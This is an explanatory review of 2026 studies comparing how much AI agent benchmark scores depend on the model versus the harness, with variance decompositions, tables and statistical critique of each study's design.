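Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran such an experiment in May 2026 to support their case for disclosing harnesses. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each of the nine pairings twice.

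The three harnesses are configurations of the same design, each limited to 50 steps. The minimal one keeps the whole conversation and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarises older steps, retrieves the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries calls that fail for temporary reasons. The full one also checks the model's work at each step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state.

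| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Gap between best and worst model | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

The variance of each model's scores across the three harnesses averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance of the three models' scores within each harness (2.37). The researchers also compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses. In six of these nine comparisons, the model that scored higher under one harness scored lower under the other. They conclude that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model.

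The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the team chose. It picked models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and built harnesses that ranged from basic to elaborate. If Kimi had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the ratio would have been about 0.18 instead of 7.8, although the harnesses would have had the same effects. The researchers limit their thesis to comparable models and say that 7.8 isn't a universal figure.

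The gaps between models are also small enough that the choice of tasks could explain them. The study gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation from its published scores puts the 95% margin on a paired difference at about ±10 points for 100 tasks. No two models in the same harness differ by more than 5 points. The benefit of the full harness is more convincing because it averages 10 points and appears in all three models.

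Six reversals out of nine is also less impressive than it sounds. With three harnesses, a pair of models can change places in at most two of the three comparisons between harnesses, so six is the maximum for three pairs. If chance alone determined the models' order in each harness, the expected number of reversals would be 4.5, and all six would occur 47% of the time.

The scores from the two runs of each pairing never differed by more than one task. This is surprisingly little, given that the median standard deviation in the repeated runs of Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100. The order of the models may therefore be fairly stable on these tasks, but it could easily change on another hundred.

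### Separating the interaction from the averages

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, provide a better way to divide the variation. They ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. They write the average score of model m in harness h on run r as

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr.

Here μ is the overall average, and α_m and β_h are how far the model's average and the harness's average lie from μ. The interaction γ_mh is the residual described earlier, and ε_mhr is how far a single run lies from its pairing's average. Because every pairing has the same number of runs, the squares of the four components, summed over all runs, add up to the total variation, so each component has a definite share of it.

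This shows that both averages in the ratio of 7.8 include the interaction. Readers can check this with the earlier invented example, in which the small model scored 40 in harness A and 50 in B, and the large one scored 55 and 57.

| Quantity | Changing the harness | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Variances with the other factor fixed | 25 and 1 | 56.25 and 12.25 |
| Average of those variances | 13 | 34.25 |
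| Part due to the main effect | 9 | 30.25 |
| Part due to the interaction | 4 | 4 |

The small model gains more from harness B than the large one does, and this difference adds the same amount to both averages. The ratio of the averages can therefore show which main effect is larger, but not how large the interaction is. In the nine scores from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. About three quarters of what they call model variance is interaction.

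The medical results look very different.

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital administration in a browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

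Part of the interaction is noise, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all the variation between them. With five models, five harnesses and three runs, chance alone should add about a third as much to the interaction as to the last column. For the clinical data workflows, that is roughly 13 of the 14.1 points, so they provide almost no evidence of a real interaction. For the patient histories, it is only about 4 of the 14.4 points.

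The ratio of harness variance to model variance also depends on which models are included. With all five models, it was below 1 on every kind of task, but with only the three in the paper's main table, it rose from 0.64 to 1.45 on the patient histories.

Wang and colleagues also found that, on the two kinds of task that require a written answer, harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent gave one. Answer rates for the same model differed by up to 54 points across harnesses. On questions that an agent answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. A low score in one of these harnesses may therefore mean that the agent ran out of time or never submitted the answer it had found.

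In a separate experiment, the researchers switched off parts of their own harness one at a time. On the browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B led GPT-OSS-120B by about 26 points with the full harness. Without the planning tool, Qwen scored the same but GPT-OSS dropped to almost zero, so the gap grew to about 44 points. Without summaries of older steps, both models failed nearly every task and the gap shrank to about 4 points. Both models used the same workflow in each comparison, but the gap between them varied by a factor of ten across the three.

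### The same models and harnesses on different tasks

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues tested four core models in four general-purpose harnesses. All the models ran on four benchmarks, and three of them also ran on two more that require images. Each pairing of model and harness attempted every task four times. The models' ranking varied a great deal on a set of 45 software repairs.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
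|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

The paper points out that MiniMax leads DeepSeek in OpenCode and trails it in Codex. Kimi leads Qwen by 27 points in OpenCode and trails it by 16 in Codex, which is stronger evidence that model rankings depend on the harness. With 45 tasks, the paired margins are roughly ±12 to ±15 points, so neither gap is likely to be chance. More runs in either harness alone would not have revealed the reversal.

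The next table applies the split from *MedicalHarness* to the published scores on the four benchmarks that all models completed. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate these shares. The interaction column includes run-to-run noise, because the paper's main results give only averages.

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, multi-step customer services | 86% | 3% | 11% |
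| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45, software repair | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench, planning with long contexts | 9% | 67% | 23% |

Every row has the same models and harnesses, so the tasks alone can determine whether the model or the harness accounts for more of the variation. On LOCA-Bench, every model did best in Codex, and MiniMax scored 87% in Codex but 13% in Pi. On VitaBench, Qwen came last in all four harnesses, so testing with any one of them would have identified it as the weakest model.

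Zhang and colleagues measured the share of runs that ended normally with a readable result. For Kimi in Codex, this share was 18 points lower than the averages predict on software repair and 14 points higher on LOCA-Bench. Across all six benchmarks, the differences almost cancelled out, so a model and harness can look unremarkable together on average while working badly on one kind of task and well on another.

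Runs can also end normally and still score poorly. On ClawMark, a test of office work over several days, every Kimi run in Codex ended normally, but the average score was 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, 88% of runs ended normally and the average was 70. In 7% of the Codex runs, Kimi gave at least one reply in which it planned an action in its reasoning but neither acted nor wrote anything. Those runs scored almost the same as the rest, so this problem doesn't explain the low average.

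### Studies in which the model mattered more

In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) tested coding agents on 101 bug fixes in AL, the programming language of Microsoft's Business Central software. They made two comparisons between harnesses and two between models, with five runs per task and a permutation test paired by task.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
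| GitHub Copilot or Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% and 57.4% | 0.728 |
| GitHub Copilot or Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.1% and 68.5% | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | GitHub Copilot | 59.8% and 65.1% | 0.026 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or GPT-5.2-Codex | GitHub Copilot | 53.7% and 60.8% | 0.019 |

Both model comparisons pass the usual 0.05 threshold and neither harness comparison does. Sun and Hansen conclude that the model appears to matter more than the harness here, but warn that four comparisons may not generalise. The evidence is even weaker than that, because if the Holm correction covers all four tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0125 for any result to be significant, and it isn't. Sun and Hansen also didn't test directly whether the model effects were larger than the harness effects.

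The data can't show whether the Opus upgrade helped equally in both harnesses. Sun and Hansen ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code only on an earlier version of the benchmark, before they clarified some task descriptions. Rerunning that pairing on the later version would complete a 2 × 2 design.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report a much larger difference between the model's effect and the harness's. They tested three models in two harnesses on scientific work such as identifying unknown ions and planning chemical syntheses. According to the abstract, the model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%.

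The body of the paper attributes the 41.4% more narrowly, to each model's measured reasoning ability in each scientific field. The researchers tested this ability with separate questions and used the results to predict how often the agent would succeed. Because a model has a different ability score in each field, the figure also reflects differences between fields and is not the same as the model share in *MedicalHarness*.

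The choice of models and harnesses also made a large effect from the model more likely. The models were GPT-4o from 2024, the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In one field, the strongest and weakest differed by more than five standard deviations in measured reasoning ability. The harnesses differed only in whether the model expresses an action in its text or through a structured channel. The statistical model also assigns each harness a single effect across all three models, so a harness that helped one model and hurt another could have an average effect near zero.

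| Study | Models | Harnesses | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Three, chosen for similar scores | Three configurations, from basic to elaborate | Harness matters more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four from different developers | Four general-purpose products | Depends on the benchmark |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open models of varied ability | Five released products | Model matters more on average |
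| Sun and Hansen | Successive releases in two families | Two polished coding products | Model appears to matter more |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three of very unequal ability | Two ways of writing an action | Model matters far more |

These results are compatible because the shares depend on what was tested. Models of similar ability account for less of the variation, as do similar harnesses. Neither share shows whether a controlled comparison of models would hold in another harness, because that depends on how model and harness interact. If a better harness added 20 points to every model's score, for example, the measured effect of model size would be the same in both harnesses.

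### Size effects in five harnesses

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested how much small models improve with size in different harnesses. The agents attempted 18 tasks, such as cleaning data or editing a set of files, and a program scored the resulting files. Three of the models were Qwen3.5 versions with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters. Wang and Huang developed both the task suite and one of the harnesses, Mingbird.

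| Harness | 0.75B | 1.9B | 4.7B | Gain from 0.75B to 4.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.664 | 0.593 | 0.968 | 0.304 |
| pi | 0.172 | 0.409 | 0.893 | 0.721 |
| goose | 0.186 | 0.372 | 0.718 | 0.532 |
| OpenCode | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.632 | 0.520 |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.150 | 0.138 |

The two smallest gains have opposite causes. Mingbird already works fairly well with the smallest model, so there is less room to improve. In mini-swe-agent, every reply must contain a command in a particular format, and none of the Qwen models does this reliably. Even if the larger model is much more capable, these format failures limit how much its results can improve.

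Mingbird's figure is also unstable. In two further sets of runs, Mingbird scored 0.503 and 0.431 with the smallest model, instead of 0.664, and 0.988 and 0.980 with the largest. The gains were 0.485 and 0.549, close to those in goose and OpenCode. The table still shows large differences between harnesses, but it doesn't establish that model size matters less in Mingbird than in the other two.

One failure shows how a harness can limit a small model's performance. In pi, the model has to use a shell command to list a folder. On one task, the smallest model got the command wrong and repeated it until its context window was full, making 274 such calls. In Mingbird, the same model could pass the folder directly to a tool, the harness blocked repeated calls and reset the context, and the model scored 0.786 on that task. When the researchers switched off the main rule against repeated calls, the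 smallest model's average score fell by 0.411 (95% interval 0.218 to 0.608).

The study leaves open whether harnesses matter more for small models in general. Mingbird's lead over the best competing harness shrank as the models grew, but mainly because pi improved so much. The gap between the best and worst of the five harnesses had no clear trend with model size. Some of the trends that did appear arose because mini-swe-agent scored near zero at most sizes, and because Mingbird and goose both got full marks on eight of the 18 tasks with the largest model. A fourth model, with 3.7 billion parameters, came from another family, so it couldn't extend the Qwen size comparison.

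### Tools that narrow the gap between sizes

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) provides more precise evidence about size, from a preregistered study with 500 tasks and five runs of each. The agent has to find the functions that must be changed to fix a bug. In the basic workflow, it can search for text, read files and list folders. A fuller workflow adds search by meaning and tools that show how parts of the program are connected.

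| Qwen3 model | Basic tools | With added tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 points |
| 4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 points |
| 14B | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 points |
| 32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 points |

The added tools reduced the gap between the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models from 17.5 points to 10. Bellam had predicted that small models would benefit more. The 1.7-billion and 4-billion models gained on average 6.3 points more than the 32-billion model, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9.

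Random results from the same tools didn't help, so the benefit came from the information the tools returned. The 32-billion-parameter model often found the right code with basic tools alone, so it had less to gain from the added ones. Small models found it less often, but they also made poorer use of it. When Bellam inserted a line showing the right functions into the first search result, the 32-billion model was more than four times as likely as the 1.7-billion one to turn it into a correct answer, after adjusting for how often each would have found the code anyway.

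The added tools narrowed the gap between the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models by 7.5 points in the first harness, but by only about 2.6 in a second harness, where agents worked through a command shell. In the second harness, the tools improved the smaller model by 12.8 points and the larger one by 10.2. The larger model found the right code much less often with the plain shell, so the tools had more room to improve its results.

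Prompt wording also affected the comparison between a small model with the added tools and a large one without them. The 4-billion-parameter model trailed the 32-billion-parameter one by 7.4 points under the main prompt, but by 4.3 and 0.4 points under two paraphrases. Bellam had set a 5-point margin in advance for calling the small model an adequate substitute, and the main test, on 1,250 tasks, could not rule out a deficit larger than that.

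### Native and shared harnesses

A native harness may suit its model better than a neutral one. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested each of five models in its own family's harness and in a simple shared one. The benchmark has 656 cases, most of which check whether an agent gathers enough evidence before it takes an action such as a refund. Each score is an average over three runs.

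| Model | Native harness | Score in native harness | Score in shared harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 67.2% | 63.4% | +3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 65.4% | 61.0% | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 63.0% | 57.5% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 66.0% | 63.9% | +2.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 37.7% | 41.0% | −3.3 |

Four models did better in their native harness than in the shared one, although a cautious margin of error on each difference is nearly ±4 points. GLM did worse in its native harness, ZCode, especially on the cases where the agent had to investigate and act. Its score on those cases, calculated from the published results, was 28.6% in ZCode and 35.5% in the shared harness. The overall difference is smaller because GLM was much better in ZCode at judging whether a proposed action should go ahead, which requires no interaction.

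Native harnesses can enlarge the difference between two models. DeepSeek leads GLM by 16.5 points in the shared harness and by 25.3 when each model runs in its own, and the extra 8.8 points don't come from the models alone. Claude and Qwen also swap ranks, but their scores are so close in both settings that this could easily be chance.

Like GLM, GPT-OSS-120B is an exception. It and Codex both come from OpenAI, but in *MedicalHarness* the model did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Codex on all four kinds of task. On the browser tasks, it scored 26% in Claude Code and 0% in Codex. Some native advantages are larger than those Lin and colleagues found. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

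Developers may train their models in their own harnesses, which would help explain such advantages, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues recommend training models on the same tasks in several harnesses, then testing them in new ones. Comparing such a model with one trained in a single harness would show how much of the native advantage comes from familiarity with the harness.

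### When to test a second harness

Testing models in one workflow is enough when the decision concerns only that workflow. It can also be enough for a broader decision if the models are far apart in performance and the weaker one's runs mostly end properly. Some of the failed runs are still worth reading, because a bad match between model and harness can produce a gap as large as Kimi's deficit in Codex.

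Researchers need a second harness to say which model is better in general. It is most useful when the models come from different families, use different tool-call formats or often fail to finish. It also helps when the gap between the models is small, since even a modest interaction between model and harness could reverse it. Size comparisons within one family also need a second harness if the smallest model may be unable to use the first one properly, as the five-harness study shows.

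The second harness should differ from the first in something important, such as how it accepts tool calls or shortens long conversations. By running both models in both harnesses, the researcher can report the size effect in each harness and an interval for the difference between the two effects.

Such an experiment detects large interactions much more easily than it rules out small ones. With 100 tasks and one run of each pairing, the 95% margin on an interaction is roughly ±14 points. Detecting an interaction of 5 points with 80% probability would take about 1,600 tasks under the same rough assumptions. A second harness is therefore mainly useful for checking whether the results depend heavily on the first, and similar results in two harnesses don't guarantee the same result in a third.

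The extra runs need not be expensive. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the final runs for all nine of their pairings cost about $216. When even a small crossed experiment isn't feasible, their proposed Harness Card at least lists the settings the result depends on, which cover execution limits, tools, context, retries and stopping, logging, output checks, and permissions. A reader can use the card to judge how closely another harness resembles the one in the study, but not to calculate how much the score would change with that harness.
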